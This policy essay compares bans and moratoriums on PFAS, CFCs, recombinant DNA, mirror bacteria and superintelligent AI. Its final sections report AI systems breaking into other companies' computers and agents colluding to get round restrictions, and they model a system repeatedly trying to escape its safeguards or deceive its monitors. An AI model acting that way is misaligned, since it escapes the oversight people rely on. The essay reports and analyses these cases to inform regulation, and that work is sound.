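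The European Chemicals Agency has two committees that review such proposals, one for risk and one for economics. Ignacio de la Flor Tejero, an official at the agency, summarises their work up to June in *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (2026). The risk committee concluded in March that existing measures do not control emissions well enough. The economic committee's draft opinion favoured a ban with derogations (exemptions) for specific uses. Its final opinion, adopted on 19 November according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, also supports a ban with specific exceptions, Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados "químicos eternos"* (2026) reports. The European Commission plans to present legislation in early 2027 (Boursorama's *Polluants éternels*, 2026), and member states will then have to approve it. Sweden plans to ban PFAS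 in everyday products sooner than the EU, as Euronews' *Sweden to ban cancer-causing 'forever chemicals' sooner than EU* (2026) reported in July.

The original proposal would have given most users 18 months to stop, and some a further five or twelve years. Industry wants longer or permanent exemptions. Chipmakers use PFAS to print circuits and to seal equipment against corrosive gases, and battery and hydrogen firms also depend on them. These companies say they know of no other material with the same combination of properties, and that testing a substitute would take more than a decade. Makers of fluoropolymers, the solid plastics among the PFAS, add that the molecules in their products are too large and inert for living cells to absorb.

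The industry's case is strong for a seal inside a chip factory but weak for ski wax. Its point about inert plastics is only partly convincing, because factories have released other PFAS while making these plastics, and someone eventually has to dispose of the plastics themselves. Producers warn that manufacturing will leave Europe, but the proposal would also cover imports, so moving a factory abroad would not restore its European sales.

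The Commission published its own essential-use criteria in April 2024, for laws on the most harmful chemicals. They keep both parts of the 1992 test. Uses necessary for health or safety include treating illness and protecting people in emergencies, and uses critical for society include supplying energy, doing research and preserving cultural heritage. An alternative qualifies if it is safer and performs well enough for society to accept, even if it is slightly less effective. For example, a raincoat that sheds a little less rain would qualify, but a surgeon's gown that lets blood through would not.

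These criteria are not binding until they become law, and the economic committee based its draft on a different standard, whether the costs to society are proportionate to the benefits. The two standards can lead to different decisions. For example, profits and jobs from a luxury coating count in its favour when officials weigh costs against benefits, but are irrelevant to whether society needs the coating. The essential-use test is quicker to apply to trivial products, but weighing costs against benefits is better for hard cases, since almost any industry can describe itself as critical. Pogorzelska (2026), in *Skandalbolag vill klassa sina egna kemikalier som ”kritiska”*, reports that a company behind a large PFAS release has been lobbying to have its chemicals classed as "critical" under a separate Commission programme.

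The number of uses has already weakened the burden of proof. The agency received more than 5,600 comments in 2023 and another 3,511 in 2026. The comments pointed to eight further sectors, including printing, machinery, explosives and military equipment, which the committees did not assess in detail. De la Flor Tejero reports that the economic committee's draft recommended a temporary derogation for every use in those sectors until somebody evaluates it. This would allow unexamined uses, at least for a time, whereas the Montreal rules forbade them.

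### Uses nobody knows yet

Inhaler makers could tell the Montreal parties what they used CFCs for, how much they needed and what they had tried instead. Nobody can do this for a technology that does not yet exist. In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a DuPont chemist looking for a new refrigerant, opened a gas cylinder and found a slippery white solid, the plastic later sold as Teflon. An official applying the essential-use test that year would have had no use to assess. The first condition, read literally, would also exclude every new technology, because society already functions without things that nobody has invented.

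Officials could instead ask what unmet need a technology might serve, such as a treatment for a disease that has none, and whether something less dangerous could meet it. These questions are useful even when the answers are uncertain, but any permission would have to lapse unless promoters produced evidence that the technology met the need.

A general ban could also let people apply for an exemption when they discover a use. They need research to find those uses, and the Montreal parties do exempt small amounts of CFCs for laboratory work. This is safe because the harm depends on the quantity released, and a few kilograms in a laboratory do almost nothing to the ozone layer. A CFC approved for an inhaler also does not spread to other uses by itself. With a technology where a single escaped sample could multiply, or one working copy could serve any purpose its owner chose, the first exemption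 might create most of the danger the ban was meant to prevent.

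## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria, judged before any accident

When chemists chose CFCs as a coolant in 1928, they could have looked for another gas at little cost, but nobody knew that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. By the time Molina and Rowland worked this out, a large industry depended on them. The British historian of science David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. People can easily change or stop a technology early on, but by the time they know what harm it does, too many firms, workers and customers rely on it.

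The Collingridge dilemma poses a problem for the argument from failed governance. The best evidence for premise 3, that safeguards will keep failing, would be a record of accidents, but that record exists only once the technology has become difficult to control.

### Ways round the dilemma

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the dilemma is real but easy to overstate. A new technology often does harm in a familiar way. If a new engine gives off soot, regulators already know what soot does. They tend to act late, as they did with cars, but they usually catch up. Airliners and reactors are harder to understand in advance, but competent organisations run them and regulators can build precautions into each one. The article also counts risks from research, rather than from products already in use, among the easier to manage, and risks that work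 through a newly discovered mechanism among the hardest. Catching up is good enough only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes are discovered quickly and cost little to correct. Governments have also tried to predict the effects of new technologies through formal assessments, but the UCLA article finds that these have rarely guided decisions about risk and have sometimes become little more than a procedure. Another approach is to stop early, before anyone depends on the technology, and make the delay worthwhile by using it to learn. Molecular biologists tried this in 1974.

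### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By the early 1970s they could put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some biologists feared that this work might accidentally create a new disease, partly because the usual host, *Escherichia coli*, is a species that lives in the human gut.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. They asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, into bacteria. They acknowledged that the danger was possible but unproven, and asked for the moratorium to last only until scientists had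 assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the organisms from spreading. There is no well-known case of anyone breaking it.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. Scientists with NIH funding had to follow them, while companies did so voluntarily.

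Morone and Woodhouse describe two kinds of containment in the guidelines. For the most hazardous experiments the NIH allowed, physical containment meant specially built laboratories with air locks, shower rooms and equipment for decontaminating the air. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This was a form of inherently safer design, because it would still work if somebody left a door open. The NIH also banned six classes of experiment, including any that deliberately released altered organisms or used more than ten litres of culture, though it could make exceptions.

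### What scientists learned, and when

The halt produced little evidence about the danger, but it gave scientists time to design containment measures. Most of the reassuring results came later, after many scientists had resumed their work.

The main host was a laboratory strain called *E. coli* K-12. In several studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of these bacteria, all of which died within a few days. Over two years, researchers tested the stools of 64 people who worked with the strain and never found it. Such tests were especially useful because they did not require anyone to make a dangerous organism.

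The NIH then paid for an attempt to make a harmful recombinant bacterium deliberately. Investigators put the DNA of a virus into *E. coli* and gave the altered bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus alone would have. Critics correctly pointed out that recombinant DNA had created a new route to disease in that one case, but laboratories already handled the virus itself, which was more dangerous.

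Experts who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that E. coli K-12 does not settle in the human gut, but they wanted more tests on people whose gut bacteria had been disturbed, for example by antibiotics. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and three more times by 1982, when it no longer prohibited any class of experiment. Members of Congress proposed sixteen bills on the research in 1977, two in 1978 and none in 1979.

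In October 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by recombinant bacteria, and a hepatitis B vaccine from recombinant yeast followed in 1986. If governments had permanently banned the research in 1974, patients would have had neither. Berg and his colleagues avoided this mistake by asking for a temporary halt to particular experiments.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of Asilomar limited the meeting to accidents and left out deliberate misuse of the new methods, which was a serious omission. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but in the years around the meeting it was building a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to develop them. Using enfeebled bacteria protects the public from a scientist's carelessness, but it does not stop a scientist who wants a robust germ from making one. It is less clear that a longer discussion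 at Asilomar would have affected a secret military programme.

Critics also objected that the public had no say, even though they might catch a new disease. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that lay people could take part in such decisions. In 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study them. After several months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions, and the council agreed. The residents reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, but the city's consent was meaningful because it could have refused.

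Critics also complained that scientists played down their disagreements once Congress threatened to regulate them. The NIH also paid for the research it regulated. Morone and Woodhouse think self-interest probably had some effect but cannot be the whole explanation. The Atomic Energy Commission had both funded and regulated nuclear power, yet experts on reactor safety never stopped disagreeing.

### Cautious trial and error

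The recombinant DNA story is Morone and Woodhouse's clearest example of how regulators can avert a catastrophe without waiting for an accident to teach them. They describe five strategies:

- Protect against the worst outcomes.
- Err on the side of caution.
- Test for the danger instead of waiting for it to appear.
- Set priorities among the risks.
- Learn from experience.

The NIH began with strict containment and outright bans, sponsored tests, monitored thousands of experiments, and loosened the rules as the results came in. People still learned by trial and error, but the strict initial rules would have kept early errors small.

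Morone and Woodhouse explain the calmer outcome by comparing recombinant DNA research with nuclear power. A government study in 1975 put the chance of the worst plausible reactor accident at one in a billion per reactor per year. The American Physical Society disputed the study's estimates of the harm, and the argument was still going on ten years later because nobody could cause such an accident to test them. With recombinant DNA, scientists could feed bacteria to volunteers and count how many of the bacteria survived. Anyone who still believed that the danger was large then had to produce evidence.

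The record does not prove that the NIH averted a catastrophe, because the danger turned out to be small and the system never had to stop an organism that could have spread. Critics thought that the NIH should have tested more thoroughly, relaxed the rules more slowly and kept the burden of proof on the researchers for longer. Morone and Woodhouse accept that regulators could have done all of this, and consider the right amount of caution partly a matter of judgement.

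### The case against mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known life builds its DNA and proteins from the same form of each. Mirror bacteria would be made entirely from the opposite forms.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. Scientists might be able to make one in ten to thirty years, according to the summary of *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), published by RAND, an American research institute.

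People once thought mirror life would be unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* cites the book *Regenesis*, in which the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis described it as a system that would contain itself because it would not interact with other life. Early enthusiasts missed the danger of an organism that can reproduce but that other organisms cannot break down. CFCs had also seemed safe because they hardly reacted with anything.

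Church was one of the 38 scientists from nine countries who published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in the journal *Science* in December 2024. They argue that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They cannot rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, and even a less capable organism could do irreversible harm.

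They do not trust safeguards to prevent this. Laboratories have accidents, and a mirror bacterium designed to depend on something found only in the laboratory might evolve out of that dependence, or somebody might remove it. Treatments could protect some people and crops, but nobody could deliver them to whole ecosystems.

The expected benefits are small by comparison. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting medicines because the body does not easily break them down. But chemists can already make such molecules without mirror bacteria. This makes premise 4, the acceptable loss, much easier to defend than it was for recombinant DNA in 1974. As with methyl isocyanate at Bhopal, people can give up the hazard and keep most of the benefits. They would lose a few possible uses, such as living mirror cells that make a drug inside a patient, but these are speculative and have alternatives.

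Adamala and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This conditional prohibition puts the burden of proof entirely on anyone who wants to go ahead.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria say their analysis is uncertain. It rests on theory and on experiments with mirror molecules, since there is no mirror organism to study. Their analysis deserves extra weight because several of them were arguing against their own ambitions. Katarzyna Adamala, the lead author, had worked towards making mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Most of the group at first doubted that the danger was serious.

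### Responses in 2025 and 2026

Scientists warned in *Science* about mirror organisms as early as 1992, but funders took little notice. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that planned to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Chinese and European funders also supported related projects. Researchers have since scaled back or abandoned this work.

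The 2024 warning had much more effect. In 2025 scientists and others at a conference held fifty years after the Asilomar meeting signed a plea not to create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Participants at a Paris conference in June also concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, according to the Institut Pasteur. Germany's biological safety commission reviewed the analysis and supported its main findings. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution.

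UN health and science advisers have taken a similar view. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), WHO sees few benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, and considers catastrophic harm plausible. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for international limits well before anyone can make a mirror organism, and suggests a dedicated global forum to set them.

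Funders can do a lot at this stage because the work would be expensive. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) suggest in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that investments of $500 million to $1 billion might speed it up, an amount few organisations could pay. They want public and private funders to promise not to support it, so that a researcher turned down by one cannot go to another. Ireland reports that several American funders have ruled out such research. Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

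The United States took the firmest step on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, including, according to a note, the creation of mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the policy works mainly through grants. Stopping privately funded work would take further legislation, which officials have only begun to consider.

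Premise 5, that people can enforce a decision to go without a technology, is therefore the weakest part of the case so far. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn that somebody might create mirror life because they dismiss the danger, think they can control it, or want a weapon. They advise the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, and to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so. That promise would be easier to keep than most promises about weapons, because an army has little use for an organism that might kill people everywhere. A government that believed it could control the organism might disagree, which is why Kalra and colleagues want countries to share their assessments of the risk.

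### How much related research to restrict

Hardly anyone now defends making a mirror bacterium, but scientists disagree about how far short of that research should stop. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. They would prevent only the making of certain advanced components that would bring a complete organism within reach.

The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. WHO notes that some scientists think nobody should build one. Others want it because it could make mirror medicines easier to manufacture. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that he would prefer people not to build one, but could accept it if they never put it into a cell.

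Fady's compromise would rely on a rule to prevent the final step, and later researchers might ignore that rule. A ban on the ribosome would be safer, but it would restrict something with a real use. How much that restriction matters depends on whether ordinary chemistry can supply the medicines cheaply enough. WHO thinks it could, but companies do not yet know which mirror medicines they will want or in what quantities.

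The people who know most about these hazards are often the ones whose work a ban would stop. Cuéllar and colleagues therefore want governments to consult ethicists, industry and civil society groups as well as synthetic biologists, which is close to what Cambridge did in 1976.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some researchers doubt anyone should call for moratoriums so long before the technology is feasible. Early alarm can stifle useful work, and nobody yet knows which of today's experiments will matter. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe replies that people who think it is too early should say what signs would show that it is time. Collingridge's dilemma supports her reply. As far as the 2024 authors know, nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, so banning that goal would put hardly anyone out of work. In a few years, companies may depend on the steps leading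 up to it.

*Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by former members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, proposes a test for individual experiments that pose a significant threat. Researchers should first ask whether the experiment addresses a problem that people need to solve to protect humanity. Making a mirror bacterium would almost certainly fail this test. Studying how the immune system responds to mirror molecules might pass, because the results could help people prepare in case somebody made a mirror bacterium anyway.

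### When one escape may be enough

In 1976 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected to recombinant DNA research, arguing that people can stop using aerosols but cannot recall a new form of life. He was right that such a release might be irreversible, but this hardly mattered for the laboratory bacteria because they died. His objection applies much better to mirror bacteria.

Premise 3 can rest on the record of laboratories in general, since there is no record of failures with mirror bacteria. Morone and Woodhouse mention a study of almost 4,000 infections caught in laboratories. Only two involved *E. coli* of any kind, which was reassuring about recombinant DNA, but the others show that germs often get past the precautions. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox, almost certainly from virus kept in a laboratory in her building. Health workers traced and vaccinated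 her contacts, and the outbreak ended. If Adamala and colleagues are right, nobody could stop mirror bacteria that way once they had spread through soil, water and wildlife.

Even a low accident rate is too high for mirror bacteria. Suppose twenty laboratories worked with them for thirty years, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of an escape every year. The chance of at least one escape would be about 45 per cent. If each laboratory's yearly risk were ten times lower, it would still be about 6 per cent. Not every escape would lead to disaster, but a chance of that size is hard to justify when chemists can make mirror molecules without the organism. The calculation also leaves out deliberate release.

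The method that worked for recombinant DNA cannot simply be repeated for mirror life. With recombinant DNA, the NIH could allow a small experiment, see what happened and adjust the rules. Kalra and colleagues argue that this approach gives little protection against mirror life, because there are few reliable early warnings and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Caution would therefore require not doing that experiment.

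The conditions for lifting the prohibition are harder to specify. Researchers can gather some useful evidence without making the organism. Fady's centre has listed experiments on questions such as whether the immune system would recognise mirror bacteria. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work, and that the evidence on immune defences is less certain. If the immune system recognised mirror molecules well, the case for a prohibition would be considerably weaker.

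But tests on separate molecules cannot show how a living organism would behave in a forest or an ocean. Experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 noted that people will not understand many of the risks unless mirror life exists, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. The condition for lifting the ban may therefore be impossible to meet safely, as with some of the halts proposed for AI. This is tolerable for mirror bacteria, because a permanent ban would take away very little that people need, as long as it did not restrict the chemistry.

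## Proposals to prohibit superintelligent AI

Nobody has made mirror bacteria or superintelligent AI. A ban on mirror bacteria would put hardly anyone out of work, but many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. These companies already sell the systems they expect to lead to it. A ban on superintelligence therefore has to specify how close to it anyone may come.

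### One sentence and two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed it, some through a parallel petition.

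The signatories are unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. People in more than one political camp therefore share the worry, but the list does not show what AI researchers as a whole think, which the first condition depends on.

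The Future of Life Institute released a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Five per cent supported the present, unregulated course. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence", but people who reject an unregulated race may still want a regulated one.

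The signatories do not all want the same kind of halt. Bengio wants research that would let people "safely advance toward superintelligence", so for him the halt is a moratorium. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far" and sees no need for it, so his position amounts to a prohibition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the proposal as a moratorium, while Russell says it is only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense".

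The Statement's first condition requires agreement that superintelligence *will* be built safely, so a safe design would not be enough if scientists expected companies to cut corners. Britain's Flowers commission asked only for proof that a method of containing nuclear waste existed. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether there is a consensus, or how much public support counts as strong. Researchers could do some of the necessary work during the halt by studying weaker systems, but they might disagree about whether the results apply to a much more capable one, as biologists do about tests on mirror molecules.

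### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

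A second part of the bill would temporarily halt the development of "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

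Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies that broke it would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Common Dreams explains as losing the right to do business. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

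The bill thus combines a prohibition with a moratorium. California's nuclear moratorium has lasted fifty years because the state cannot meet its condition. The federal government could meet the bill's condition itself, but politics could lead it to do so too early or too late. A president who opposed the moratorium could staff the department quickly and approve lenient rules, while a Congress that supported it could withhold the money for staff.

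These proposals are unlikely to be adopted soon. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The bill had not passed by early December and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar now wants the next Congress to pass a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI.

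### The British bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the British Parliament. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with a parliamentary lawyer, as a first step towards an international agreement (ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can overcome or evade the authorities (Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). ControlAI's full draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists the authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

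The draft also covers three kinds of precursor. Suppliers of computing power would have to keep records of their customers. Developers would have to take precautions against improving four skills that a system might use without meaningful human direction: carrying out cyberattacks, harmfully manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. The draft would ban any deliberate attempt to automate AI research.

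Under the draft, a person who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence could go to prison for life. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Someone who did the work intentionally could not argue in defence that it was meant to be beneficial or that it followed a voluntary safety code. A court deciding whether a developer had been reckless would disregard precautions meant to manage a superintelligence once it existed. By giving no weight to promises of careful handling, the draft in effect turns the argument from failed governance into criminal law.

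The UK government will not support the bill, which it says is not the "right approach", but it is exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support, and this one had not become law by December. Sobel points to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians, but they have endorsed binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is a broader aim than a ban.

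### Where the line falls

The word "superintelligence" covers quite different machines in these texts.

| Source of the definition | What counts as superintelligence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, note to the Statement | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Dangerous systems might fall short of it |
| Sanders and Casar, early summary | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks | May include systems no more capable than people |
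| Stan, on the bill as introduced | Beats human performance in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Which humans it has to beat |
| ControlAI, British draft | Could seriously damage national security by overcoming the authorities | Hard to establish before it happens |

The American sponsors published their summary, with the "matches or exceeds" wording, on 3 September. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so if the summary had been law, his statement could have been used as evidence against the company. The later wording requires a system to do better than humans, but that threshold is much lower if the comparison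 is with an average adult rather than the best specialist in every field.

Definitions based on power avoid comparisons with human test scores. An earlier British proposal, in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered systems that could autonomously compromise national security, escape oversight and "upend international stability". Because nobody can safely test whether a machine could defeat an army, both bills also restrict abilities that might lead to superintelligence. These restrictions would affect companies first.

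The American bill would ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The six listed include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason objects that this would outlaw AI already in use, since the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. The two positions seem hard to reconcile unless courts read "automate" very narrowly.

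If Reason's reading is correct, the argument needs a much stronger premise 4, because the prohibition would take away current models that people rely on, not just the possible benefits of a machine that nobody has built. The British draft has a milder form of the same problem, since training a model to find security flaws so that customers can fix them also improves the model's ability to attack.

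Limits on computing power are easier to apply, because companies can count operations before they know what a system can do, but the number of operations is a poor guide to danger. The bill's threshold is a tenth of the one in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an American proposal for compulsory testing. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. If engineers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a system that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁵ within four years. The Risk Evaluation Act would let officials propose a new definition, but this helps only if they notice the change in time.

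### Severe harm and the need for safeguards

Premise 1, that the possible harm is severe, is partly settled by definition, because a system that can disempower humanity or defeat the British state is plainly a severe hazard. The dispute is then whether anyone could build such a system.

If superintelligence is defined by performance, its danger needs more proof, because a machine might outdo people at most mental tasks without having any power over them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress this distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and think people can keep control of capable systems by limiting what they are allowed to do. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligence would be able to improve and copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. These predictions rest on theory and the behaviour of weaker systems, but they describe a realistic danger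 if companies build AI to act independently and connect it to important computer systems. Premise 4 covers whether the gains might still justify the risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate, and whether anyone may take that risk without the public's consent.

Premise 2, that avoiding the harm depends on safeguards, would be false if engineers could remove the hazard. Bengio wants to find out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which would be the purest form of inherently safer design. As a substitute for superintelligence, other signatories favour controllable tools for particular problems in medicine or energy. Both ideas resemble making a pesticide without storing methyl isocyanate. The British draft would similarly require developers to filter dangerous material out of training data and to avoid rewarding dangerous skills.

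Nobody yet knows how to remove the hazard from a general-purpose system. Customers pay for the ability to plan, write software and persuade people, and the same ability would make a hostile system dangerous. The British draft reflects this difficulty by requiring developers to watch for harmless abilities that might carry over into dangerous ones. Premise 2 is therefore true for now of the systems the companies say they want, but much less true of specialised tools.

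### The evidence of failed governance

The sponsors of the American bill rely heavily on the companies' own statements. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their technology advanced beyond their ability to keep it safe. According to the sponsors, none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up its promise. This does not prove that any of them broke its promise, because each company decides for itself when to stop. That discretion makes the promises a weak safeguard, even if the companies are honest.

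The sponsors also cite recent incidents. The three companies acknowledged that their AI systems had gone beyond their intended functions and broken into other firms' computers. In another case, AI agents at OpenAI worked together to get round the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

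Some AI company employees have endorsed the Sanders bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the present course. Such warnings deserve weight because these employees know the systems and their careers depend on the industry. Some of the biologists who warned about mirror life were in a similar position, having worked towards making it. But the most worried employees are also the most likely to sign a statement or talk to a reporter. Executives' warnings are more ambiguous, because calling a product dangerously powerful can also help sell it.

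The natural reply is that the incidents were security failures. Companies gave AI systems too much access, did not isolate them properly and monitored them too little. Engineers know how to restrict access, separate networks and raise an alarm when a program behaves oddly, so companies can fix these faults, just as shipowners made tankers safer by fitting double hulls.

This reply is more convincing about each incident alone than about the pattern, because similar failures at three competing companies within weeks are hard to blame on careless management at one of them. The failures suggest a general cause, perhaps that the companies are all releasing more capable systems faster than they can learn to control them. Reason cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because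 AI was helping with the research. Safeguards would have to improve at a similar pace.

A better objection to premise 3 is that governments have barely tried to regulate advanced AI. Casar complained that it was "less regulated than the average food truck". That is a good reason to regulate it, but it also means there is little record of government regulation failing. West, Texas, had no fire code when its fertiliser store exploded, and the obvious lesson was to write one. The evidence shows fairly clearly that companies should not supervise themselves, but it does not yet show that a competent regulator with power to inspect and stop them would fail.

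Sobel's main argument for a ban, as he told Parliament, is that no "company, government or individual" knows how to keep superintelligence under control. If that is true, the necessary safeguard does not exist, and even honest inspections could not provide it. This argument does not depend on past incidents and is a stronger basis for prohibition than they are. But it supports a ban only until somebody finds a method of control, a position closer to the Statement's than to either bill's.

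### How AI differs from a dangerous substance

A trained AI model is a file that anyone who steals it can easily copy, whereas a tank of chlorine has one location and a few known uses. Reducing the stock worked for methyl isocyanate, but it does not help with AI if a single copy is enough to cause harm. In this respect AI is more like a living organism, although a model needs computers to run on, and governments can track large concentrations of them.

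AI is also general-purpose, so exemptions for essential uses would work less well than they did for CFCs in inhalers. A model approved for drug discovery may also be able to write malicious software unless further safeguards prevent it.

The most important difference between superintelligent AI and a hazardous material such as ammonium nitrate is that a sufficiently capable AI system might work against its own safeguards. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail to stop one attempt in 100, so that one attempt in a million gets past all three. If a thousand copies of a system each made ten attempts a day, the chance that at least one attempt would succeed would be about 1 per cent within a day, 13 per cent within two weeks and 63 per cent within 100 days.

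The calculation assumes that the system keeps trying and that nobody reacts to its failed attempts. A company that noticed them on the first day could shut everything down before much harm was done, which is a strong argument for better monitoring. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards are independent, but they may not be. A system that understood how its monitors worked might deceive all of them in the same way, as bad management disabled every layer of protection at Bhopal. Repairs that stop careless systems may fail against one that is trying to escape, and today's incidents are only partial evidence of how often that would happen.

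### Does precaution require a ban?

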